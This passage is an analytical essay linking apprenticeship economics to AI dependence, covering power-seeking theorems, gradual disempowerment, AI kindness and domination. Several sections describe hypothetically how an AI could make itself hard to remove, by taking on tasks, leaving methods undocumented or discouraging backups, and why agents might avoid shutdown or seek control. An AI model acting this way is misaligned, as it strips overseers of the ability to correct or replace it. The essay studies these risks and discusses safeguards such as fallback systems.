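At 5 percent interest, different lengths of training have these results, with the gains measured in years of full output:

| Length of training | Novice's output at the start | Gain to the expert | Gain to the novice |
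|---|---|---|---|
| None (everything at once) | 100% | 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 years | 78% | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| 10 years | 61% | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| 20 years | 37% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 30 years | 22% | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The expert does best when the teaching takes 20 years, even though she could teach everything in an afternoon. She gets 1.3 more than she would over 10 years, and the novice gets 4.8 less. Together they lose about a quarter of what the knowledge could have produced if she had taught everything at once. At 10 percent interest, the best length for her is 10 years, and he again starts at 37 percent.

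The expert has kept the novice's outside option low and has already taken from him everything he would gain by staying. He would therefore do just as well by leaving at any point, so an outsider might not notice that she is holding him back.

### Why patience makes it worse

A patient novice will work for a reward that is further away, so the expert can stretch out the teaching without having to give him much more now. A patient expert is also more willing to wait for an extra payment. In the version with periods, teaching everything over two periods brings her one payment worth δ, the discount factor, and teaching over three brings her two payments worth δ² each. If δ is 0.9, she takes three periods, because they bring her 1.62 rather than 0.9. If δ is 0.4, she takes two, because three would bring her only 0.32 rather than 0.4.

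Garicano and Rayo point out that a longer horizon or a more reliable partner slows the teaching down, contrary to the usual expectation. In the earlier example, patience gave A a reason to teach because A gained 30 a year from trading with an independent B. Here the expert gets nothing from the novice once he knows everything, so patience only makes her want to delay the end of his training.

Very little of this delay is needed to cover the cost of teaching. If teaching cost the expert two years of full output at the start, a little over two years of training would repay her at 5 percent interest, and about 2.6 years would at 10 percent. An expert who only has to recover her costs therefore needs a shorter training period if she is more patient, meaning that her interest rate is lower.

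### Overwork

In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019), the expert also decides how hard the novice works. He can do skilled work, which becomes more productive as he learns, or menial work, which doesn't. Since he has no money to pay her, she requires extra effort instead, even when the burden on him exceeds the value of the work. If all the work is menial, the burden of the last hour he works is twice the value of what that hour produces halfway through training. A quarter of the way through, it is four times the value, unless he is already working as hard as a person can.

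The overwork shrinks to nothing by the end. If the expert plans heavy work for year 15, leaving becomes more attractive to the learner in every earlier year, so she has to teach him less throughout those years to keep him, whereas heavy work in the first month affects only that month.

Overworking a novice on menial tasks leaves the length of training at 1/r, where r is the interest rate. Overworking him on skilled tasks shortens it, because the teacher gets more out of an overworked novice who knows more. In one example from a 2017 draft of the paper, Fudenberg and Rayo find a best length of about 10.5 years at an interest rate where menial work alone would give 20.

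### Evidence from real apprenticeships

Many real apprenticeships look like this. Fudenberg and Rayo cite a 1992 study in which surgical residents averaged 98 hours a week in hospital, including about 20 on menial tasks. Apprentice woodcarvers in the 17th and 18th centuries might sweep floors and light stoves for a year or two before learning to sharpen tools. The 2017 draft describes George Herbert, an apprentice shoemaker who often worked from three or four in the morning until ten at night. His father threatened legal action, but the threat failed because the master could retaliate by withholding instruction.

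These cases show long hours and menial work, but none measures how quickly the trainees could have learned. Trainee surgeons may progress slowly because faster progress would harm patients, and Herbert's master may simply have wanted cheap labour. Rayo argues that an employer who overworked trainees to test their ability would give them difficult tasks, since menial work shows little about who is clever. Fudenberg and Rayo accept that their model fits law firms and banks less well, because these firms pay novices more than other careers do and many novices leave before finishing training.

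More distinctively, the model predicts that novices who can pay enough will finish sooner. Adam Smith reported that apprentices who couldn't pay the master gave time instead, often serving longer than usual. The usual term was about seven years, which the simple formula gives only if the interest rate is about 14 percent. A poor family in the 18th century might have faced such a rate, but the formula explains why training drags on better than it predicts how long it will last.

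In *Working to Learn*, Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo (2021) assume that learning takes time. They find that the novice first learns as fast as he can, and then the master slows him down. In their model, slow teaching also benefits the novice. It gives him a reason to stay on, so the master can afford to pay him more than he produces at the beginning. In slides for the paper, they add that the slow phase remains even when the novice has a lot of bargaining power.

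Regulators can make things worse by limiting only one part of the bargain. A cap on hours can lead the expert to stretch out training, and a cap on the length of training can lead her to demand more work. In 2003, the body that accredits American medical residencies limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week. It later authorised a trial that lengthened family medicine residencies from three years to four. The model predicts this kind of lengthening, although supporters of the trial said that shorter hours had left too little time for teaching.

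### What would remove the motive

The expert has no reason to teach slowly if the novice can pay enough up front. At 5 percent interest, all of the expert's knowledge is worth 20 years of full output, and a novice who could pay that much would learn everything on the first day. One with 12 years' worth would start with 60 percent of the knowledge and finish in about 10 years. But one with less than about 7.4 years' worth, perhaps from a small student loan, would hand it all over and learn no faster, because the expert would charge him for the first lesson, which she would otherwise have given away.

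Competition between teachers helps less reliably. Garicano and Rayo consider equal numbers of experts and novices, with each expert able to train only one novice. In the best outcome for the novices, every expert teaches everything immediately and for free. But in a simplified version with at most two rounds of teaching, there is also a stable outcome where competition speeds up teaching only for novices with some money, while those with none wait as long as they would with a single teacher.

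The expert could also teach everything at once if the novice could commit to working for her afterwards, as indentures once allowed. A certificate that only the expert can issue has a similar effect. She can withhold the certificate instead of knowledge, because the novice will keep working for it after he has nothing left to learn.

The novice may also need something the expert owns, such as a brand or a factory, to make full use of what he knows. If he would produce only three quarters as much without it, then at 5 percent interest, training lasts about 15 years instead of 20, but afterwards he pays the expert a quarter of his output forever.

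The food company Danone set up a joint venture with the Chinese drinks maker Wahaha in 1996, and by 2007 Wahaha could make all the drinks on its own. Danone accused it of selling them outside the venture, lost its cases in the Chinese courts, and settled in 2009 for $300 million, leaving the trademarks with Wahaha. Garicano and Rayo conclude that Danone should have acted from the start to make leaving less valuable to Wahaha, for instance through trademarks. In other words, they advise the stronger party to keep the weaker one dependent.

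The most profitable length of training for the expert also depends on how the novice's output affects her other income. If every 100 he produces also adds 25 to her income, perhaps because a good junior partner improves the firm's reputation, the best length at 5 percent interest falls to about 16 years. If every 100 instead costs her 20 in lost customers, it rises to about 25 years. An expert who has no use for the novice's output gains nothing by teaching him, slowly or quickly, so she may not bother unless she wishes him well.

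### When AI does the novice's work

AI systems now do some of the work that novices used to do in exchange for training. *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If software does the review, the associate has less to offer the firm in return for training.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI to their model. A novice is now useful only once he knows enough to outperform an AI system, but AI may also raise what a fully trained person can produce. Training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who can just outperform the AI system. This fits the 1/e rule, since an expert who was already going to bring the novice to 37 percent of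 full output for free loses nothing if the AI system can't reach that level.

If the ratio is below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, so training is shorter. With a ratio of 2, the novice would have to start at half of full output. At 5 percent growth a year, he would finish in about 14 years instead of 20. This seems better for him, but the expert earns less by training him and may decide not to. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo warns that if this happened throughout the economy, society would start losing knowledge instead of accumulating it.

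Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Kellogg Insight mentions research showing that hiring has declined for entry-level workers, but not experienced ones, in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. In his essay, Garicano cites a 25 percent fall in new-graduate hiring, but he calls such figures the weakest type of correlation, and companies were also correcting for having hired too many people in 2021.

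### A teacher who keeps learning

In Garicano and Rayo's original model, dependence has to end. As the novice's output grows, he gives up more each year by staying, so the expert has to teach him more each year to keep him, and eventually she has nothing left to teach. An expert who keeps learning might never reach that point.

Suppose the novice has caught up with his teacher and produces 100 a year, and her discoveries this year would raise his output by 2 percent. An extra 2 a year forever is worth 40 at 5 percent interest, so she can charge him up to 40 for them. If she keeps making discoveries at this rate, she can charge the same share of his output every year without holding anything back. If her discoveries would raise his output by 5 percent a year, they are worth 100, his whole output for the year. If they would raise it by more than that, he can't afford all of them even with his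 whole output, so he falls further behind every year. A superintelligence that kept improving could be a teacher of this kind if it wanted something people could pay with.

This assumes that the novice can't make the discoveries himself or learn them from someone else. In the 2 percent case, a novice who could make them would save 40 this year and 2 percent more each year after that, which is worth about 1,330 today. He can't pay that much out of an output of 100, so the expert also has a reason to be slow in teaching him how to make discoveries.

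## How reliance makes a system hard to remove

A teacher who keeps learning holds on to her pupil because he always has more to gain from her. A party that has started doing harm can also keep its place if the other side would lose even more by removing it.

Suppose a port lets an AI system route its containers. The managers will remove the system if they expect it to do more harm in a year than the port would lose without it. At first the old dispatchers still work there, and the port would lose 10 a year without the system. Six years later the dispatchers have retired, the timetable depends on the system's speed, and the port would lose 50. A fault that does between 10 and 50 of harm a year would have led the managers to remove the system at the start, but now they would keep it, even though the system is no safer and has done nothing to protect itself.

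The managers could rebuild the capacity they lost by hiring and training new dispatchers. Suppose this costs 60 and brings the cost of going without the system back down to 10 a year. If the system's fault does 30 of harm a year, replacing the system then saves 20 a year, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9 the saving is worth 180, so the managers should pay for the rebuilding. At 0.5 it is worth only 20, so they put up with the fault. A manager who expects to leave in two years would bear the full cost of 60 but see at most 40 of the savings.

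*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a whole society can become dependent on AI. Once AI systems set the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up, and each step looks sensible because it saves time or money. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking a collapse, just as nobody can shut off a power grid without causing enormous harm.

Engineers can replace power stations one at a time even though people rely on electricity. Similarly, a port that could switch to a rival's routing system over a weekend would depend heavily on AI but very little on its current system. Reliance therefore makes AI in general harder to remove than any one model, unless the port's records and procedures work only with that model.

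### Why many different agents would want to stay

The points so far apply whatever the system's goals are. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that capable agents with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, because certain things help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips can both achieve more if they keep running, keep their present goals, and have more money and information.

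Being hard to remove helps an agent keep running. It could hide its faults or fight the people trying to switch it off, but making itself indispensable is less risky, because people welcome most of the steps. It could take on more tasks, leave its methods undocumented, or advise against paying for a backup. An outsider would struggle to tell some of this from good service. (An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to let them switch it off, as in the off-switch game.)

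### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to turn this argument into mathematics. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and wants the highest total value across all of them. They proved that if the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can take resources from it without a net loss, and can use them to gain something elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from that region. An agent that cares a little about the region may still take them. If changing the region would lose the agent at most 5, by its own values, it takes the resources whenever they would bring more than 5 elsewhere.

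Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. They defined the agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could collect from there, across the different rewards it might have. They proved that a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, and that under certain conditions the best plan tends to lead towards the larger set of options. Shutdown has the fewest options because the agent cannot leave that state.

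Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it could stay for good. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems, whose proofs he doesn't dispute, don't make it likely that AI will disempower humanity. Turner's theorems rest on counting possible rewards, but developers choose rewards deliberately. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her, and the number of immoral options doesn't make a decent person likely to take one. In the model with regions, developers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then bring resources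 into it.

Thorstad also shows that counting states can easily give the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If the example above had nine such states instead of one, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland three times in four. A sophisticated agent might treat all nine as much the same, but in that case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. If the agent does treat them as different, developers could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland.

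This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but the informal argument doesn't need counting. A system trying to finish the port's timetable can't finish it if it isn't working on it.

Thorstad's other main objection is that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and that an agent can pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity for good. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that language models already understand morality well enough to avoid crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it said no. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of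 what it would do in the middle of a long task, especially if the harmful step were less obvious.

Becoming hard to remove also takes far less ambition than taking over the world. Thorstad says he very much hopes to be paid every month. An employee who shares that hope and would never rob a bank might still put off training a replacement.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. He models an agent with randomly chosen goals and finds that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense. But he proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For instance, whether a bigger budget or better information gives an agent more power may depend on those goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost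 any goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore of little use for predicting what a port's routing system would do on an ordinary day, and more useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do if it could take control.

### Reliance that nobody intends

Sensible decisions can make hard-to-remove systems common, even if no system has goals of its own. Suppose organisations adopt 200 AI systems. Going without a system would mean a loss of 10 for half of them and 50 for the other half, and in each half the expected harms range evenly from 0 to 60. If every organisation follows the port's rule and removes a system only when its expected harm exceeds the loss from going without it, about 17 of the easily removed systems stay in use, along with about 83 of the others. The remaining hard-to-remove systems also do five times as much harm on average, 25 compared with 5.

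*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control without anyone intending it. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. AI could end that need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would then be less able to steer these institutions. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. As people came to rely on AI, they would lose more by removing it, while companies and governments would lose less by ignoring people.

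Consumer spending is around 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, income will no longer go mainly to workers unless someone redistributes it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to faster competitors. Companies that employ people also face payroll costs, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to AI systems.

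Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies may stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to master it soon. This makes it harder to go back to human workers if the machines perform worse than expected. People might remain well off for a while even as their share of a growing economy shrank. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people to carry its beliefs and customs. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits how much damage beliefs can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on. They give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended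 up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. A pattern can therefore pass from one model to another, although in this case people did much of the spreading and Sydney did little harm.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might never refuse, and automated surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. If tax revenue came mainly from AI, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens productive, just as Olson's stationary bandit would lose his reason to protect his subjects if he no longer relied on taxing them.

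The closest comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. They are better evidence that a government can provide for people while giving them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't always deprive citizens of political power.

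The economy, culture and the state may fail to correct each other, because a company can spend its profits on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government while it depends less on them. The tax that *Position* recommends carries this risk too, since it would make AI a source of public revenue.

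### Which steps could fail

One objection to the claim that people who lose their work will also lose influence is that those who own the AI systems might keep legal control of them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's (2025) example of the English landed aristocracy, who held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, some aristocrats became industrialists, and those who lost power did not necessarily become poor. A bigger weakness of the objection is that ownership protects only owners, and many people own very little.

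*How to Count AIs* puts more trust in politics, arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains, particularly to those who lose their jobs. This challenges the claim that people can steer institutions only while the institutions need them. Pensioners are a good example in support of the paper's view, since they do little paid work and governments still compete for their votes. But those governments need workers, soldiers and officials, most of whom expect to become pensioners themselves. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a state that needs hardly anyone. People there might still vote while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. No country has yet been in that position, so the examples of pensioners and oil states can't settle the question.

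*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios also assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. If AI development still needs skilled people and paying customers, a society that impoverished them could slow its own progress, and institutions would need people again. People would lose this protection once machines could do all the research and production themselves.

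Other people accept the whole chain of events but deny that it ends badly. They may be happy to hand over decisions because they like the results, and some think that leaving the future to AI systems need not be worse than leaving it to our children. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes losing the capacity to build a good life from humanity losing its influence over civilisation. Someone might willingly give up that influence if their own life went well. Bales also gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. But they can leave the team, and consent means much less when nobody can withdraw it. People could also agree to each step without agreeing to the final outcome.

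### Whether people can take the work back

The October 2026 failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes testing whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, rather than whether they still have the right to. Monarchs who lost power to ministers often kept the right to take it back. To intervene, people need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the system while essential services continue.

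The analysis recommends independent fallback systems, people who retain the necessary skills, and handovers tested in advance. These make going without the AI system less disruptive, so people can remove it over smaller harms. They also cost money, partly because people need regular practice to keep their skills.

Suppose the port's staff route the containers themselves one weekend a month. This costs 3 a year and keeps the cost of going without the system at 15 a year instead of 50. If the system develops a fault that does 40 of harm a year, the managers can now remove it and save 25 a year. The practice is worth its cost if they expect such a fault to be present in more than about one year in eight. A rival port that skips the practice saves 3 a year and looks better run until something goes wrong.

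A fallback helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails, and it might not if both run on the same model or in the same data centre. Extra copies of the AI system can keep the containers moving when one copy breaks, but they also make the process harder to stop.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reports no measurements, so it doesn't establish how well any of these precautions work. It does suggest things researchers could measure, such as how often people who notice a danger in time succeed in intervening. The port could begin by switching its system off for a day and counting the containers that still reach the right ship.

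A port that passes this test on its own could still be in trouble if every port relies on the same system. When the system fails at one port, that port can borrow dispatchers from the port down the coast, but if it fails everywhere at once, all the ports will need the same few retired dispatchers.

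## Whether a stronger party that cares would end dependence

Thompson's superintelligence cares only about its own gain, as does Garicano and Rayo's expert. Paul Christiano, who researches how to stop AI systems from harming people, argues that a real superintelligence might care slightly about people, and that even very slight concern could be enough for it to spare them.

### How much kindness survival would take

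Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources that it would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. For example, someone who would replace the world's cows with better-looking ones may like cows, but isn't being kind to the ones being replaced.

Paul Christiano estimated that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what weak agents want. He understood Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI system would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. He found it strange to be that confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind than people, since people are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed.

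It matters whether the system gives people a billionth of its resources or a trillionth. By Yudkowsky's figures, a system that enclosed the Sun could leave the Earth all its sunlight by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A trillionth would be about one 450th of the Earth's sunlight. That is still over 400 times the energy that eight billion human bodies run on, but the Earth would freeze, so the system would have to house and feed everyone. Christiano doesn't think people would have to die if the system cared enough to give them a billionth. At a trillionth, he accepts that it becomes important whether the system keeps people alive or only stores records of their brains.

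Christiano argues that AI systems might be kind because developers train them to imitate people and to behave kindly towards them, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness as whatever produced it in humans. The objection he found strongest is that evolution shaped people before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become cleverer, and this continued training might remove any leftover kindness. But he thinks this would happen only if kindness made a system do worse in training.

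Competition between AI systems could remove a stronger system's care for weaker parties, but very slowly, because a system that reinvests everything grows only about a millionth faster than one that gives away a millionth of its income.

Several readers pointed out that cows are not an entirely reassuring example. People spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but vastly more on eating animals. Christiano claims only that we don't kill weak agents for trivial reasons, so his argument is reassuring only where killing people would gain the system very little. He estimates about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

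### What the kindness is aimed at

Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if a system spent even a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubted that it would find that way. It might grant people's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. He also asked what such a system would do for a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up.

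Soares doubted that even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He suspected that people who met a young alien civilisation would do something similar. The stronger party could then spend the share of resources meant for the weak on something it likes slightly better.

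Christiano replied that when ordinary people find that someone hates their help, they try something else. Respecting what others want usually includes letting them run their own lives. Soares answered that people might never find the help unwelcome. They could approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could permanently commit themselves to their current beliefs.

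Soares and Christiano ended their discussion without agreeing. Soares now found it slightly more plausible that an AI system with the wrong goals might keep people alive and change them to suit itself, and he gave this at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Christiano still thought it was misleading to say that helping people in a way they can accept requires a very rare kind of caring.

### What slight kindness can't pay for

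They were arguing mostly about survival, which would cost a superintelligence very little. Ending people's dependence could cost it much more.

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert's gain from training a novice for T years is T × e^(−rT), where r is the interest rate. At 5 percent interest, she earns most by spreading her teaching over 20 years. If she is willing to give up a share of those earnings, she can free the novice sooner. Giving up a millionth frees him about ten days early, and giving up a hundredth frees him about 2.7 years early. If she gives up half, he finishes in about 4.6 years. She would have to give up all her earnings to teach him everything on the first day.

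If a stronger party profits from people's dependence but cares about them a little, it could save their lives and still do almost nothing to free them. A superintelligence that gained nothing from their dependence could end it while giving up little, provided it wanted them to be independent as well as alive.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that any capable AI agent would quickly acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he concluded people shouldn't try to dominate such systems, and that developers should give them maternal instincts instead. He said a mother and her baby are our only example of someone less intelligent controlling someone more intelligent.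 He expected most of these systems to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

Babies do have some power over their mothers. In Emerson's terms, a mother depends on her baby because she badly wants this particular baby to be well, and no other baby will do. This power extends only as far as her concern. The baby's crying brings her to the cot, but she still decides what it eats and where it lives. A toddler who cries for a fourth biscuit usually doesn't get it.

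One mother of two objected that maternal instinct often gives way to exhaustion, and that some mothers disguise control as concern. Exhaustion may not be a problem for an AI system, which wouldn't have to get tired or have a career that competed with its children. Control would still be a problem, because even a tireless mother wants things for her child that the child doesn't want. Nobody knows how to build maternal instinct precisely, either, and an AI that got it slightly wrong could resemble a parent who uses a child for her own gratification. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton's proposal set off a dispute among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. If AI is only a tool, it may have no motives that could be made maternal.

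Hinton's later remarks make the baby's control look weaker. In September 2026 he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it. But he said it would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done", as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). He also said today's systems care mainly about whatever goal people give them.

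The following month, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, Hinton again argued that AI should be like a mother rather than an obedient assistant, according to Magdaleno's *KI als Mutter* (2026). But he wondered whether the protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, EconoTimes reports in *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). A year earlier, he had expected most such systems to keep it.

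Teneriffa News' *Hinton auf Teneriffa* (2026) covers another of Hinton's worries, that people may one day be as unable to understand AI as rats are to understand prime numbers, and may have to believe what it tells them. Kindness doesn't remove that kind of dependence. A kind doctor can explain a diagnosis or recommend a second opinion, but even a kind person can't explain prime numbers to a rat. People could ask a second AI system if they had some reason to trust it more than the first.

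### Parents, pet owners and guardians

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was more cheerful in 2015, when he said that people would like to live as a family pet does, with someone always looking after them. A good pet owner and a good parent both love the one who depends on them, but only the parent is trying to raise someone who can leave.

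A simple example shows why two carers might act so differently. Suppose a carer has time either to make someone's life more comfortable or to teach them to manage alone:

| How the carer spends the time | Life with the carer | Life without the carer | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Teaching | 70 | 60 | 10 |

If the carer is certain to stay, comfort is better than teaching, by 90 to 70. If there is a chance p that the person will have to live without the carer, comfort is worth 90 − 60p on average and teaching is worth 70 − 10p, so teaching is better only when p is above 0.4.

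Parents usually expect their children to outlive them, so p is close to 1. Pet owners usually expect the opposite, and few teach their pets to feed themselves. A superintelligence that could restore itself from backups might expect to outlive everyone. If it cared only about how well people's lives went, it could love them as much as any parent does and still have no reason to teach them anything. It would have a reason if it took seriously that it might fail, or if people minded being dependent so much that the comfortable life was worth less than 70 to them. It might also value their independence for its own sake, as many parents do.

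An adult's guardian makes decisions for someone who already has views about how to live. Suppose a woman becomes guardian to her brother after he has a stroke. If she cares most about his survival, she sells his motorbike. If she cares most about his comfort, she moves him somewhere without stairs and hires people to do everything for him. If she wants his approval, she does whatever he thanks her for, which may not include making him practise walking. If she wants him to be independent, she makes him practise anyway, and he sometimes falls. She may love him equally in all four cases, but she is trying to end his dependence on her only in the last.

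Hinton's comparison doesn't specify which of these an AI system would care about. The baby in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) is helpless, and its greatest needs are survival and comfort. A mother's care changes as her children grow, partly because they catch up with her. People wouldn't catch up with a superintelligence that kept improving. If it went on caring for them as a mother cares for a newborn, they would live much more like Wozniak's family pet than like grown-up children.

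### Pettit's theory of domination

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that a future as AI's pets would be a disaster even if the owner were kind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's theory of domination, which explains why someone can be unfree while nobody is stopping them from doing anything. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it has:

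1. the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in choices the other party is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party can interfere without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. Pettit adds that interference is not arbitrary only if those people can also contest the decision effectively. A tax that citizens can challenge and vote out interferes with them without dominating them. A horse whose rider lets it wander is still under the rider's control, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

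Pettit's view belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts it with what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of obstacles to action. On Berlin's account, the wandering horse is free until the rider pulls the reins. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, defend a view closer to Berlin's, that power takes away very little freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it.

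### Sparrow's argument

The argument from Pettit's conditions to Sparrow's conclusion has four steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they couldn't stop it.
3. Power that people can't check is arbitrary, however kind its holder is.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they would be unfree.

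Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence has a strong reason to stop that research, even if the system would be friendly.

The third step, that power can be arbitrary even when its holder only ever uses it for your good, is the one most people resist. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He considers a system that asks people what they want, listens to their discussions and then carries out their decisions. This would be better, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that those in power must listen to reasons and the public must be able to stop them if it isn't convinced. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

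Pettit also proposed an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might react. Even those who never worried would know that they survived only because it let them.

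Whether the second step is true depends on facts about future AI systems. Sparrow takes it from writers who believe a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, and he calls this belief an article of faith among them. A very capable system that people could reliably switch off would have less power over them than he assumes.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why a legal right to override the system wouldn't be enough. Central banks make decisions without asking voters, but legislators understand roughly what the banks are doing and sometimes change their instructions. When an institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to reform it, perhaps by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. But if the domination comes from a gap in capability, reform doesn't close the gap. The port's managers had a similar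 problem with their routing system.

### A system that can't want to harm people

Sparrow admits that a superintelligence that could never want to act against people would push republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He first answers that the system could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would still be at its mercy. He then says that people would keep their freedom if the system couldn't act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with that limit would count as a real agent.

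These two answers don't fit together well. If domination depends on what the system could do if it wanted to, making it unable to want to changes nothing. If that inability is enough to prevent domination, Sparrow's remaining objections are about whether we could build such a friendly system.

He gives a better answer when he warns that a system with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of people's interests, which might be wrong. Suppose a system can't want to harm people and counts drinking alcohol as harm. It closes every brewery, and although it listens to complaints, its fixed motives prevent it from reopening the breweries. By Pettit's test it dominates people, because they can't effectively contest what it does. If they could change its definition of harm, they would have some control over its power, but its motives would no longer be fixed. People would then be free because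 they could correct the system, rather than because it couldn't want to harm them.

That ability would also give people great power over the system. Sparrow sees a deep tension between AI's freedom and ours. If AI systems can make choices of their own, their developers already dominate them by Pettit's conditions, because developers can retrain or delete them at will. Some people who are willing to let AI systems inherit the future object to this kind of power. As Christiano summarises their view, we shouldn't try to make AI systems do people's bidding forever, because we wouldn't want that if the positions were reversed.

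### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck's reply to Sparrow in the same journal, *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), applies Sparrow's reasoning to a perfectly good and all-powerful God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow God, and people would certainly fail the eyeball test. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope that no such God exists. Luck expects many people to find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God.

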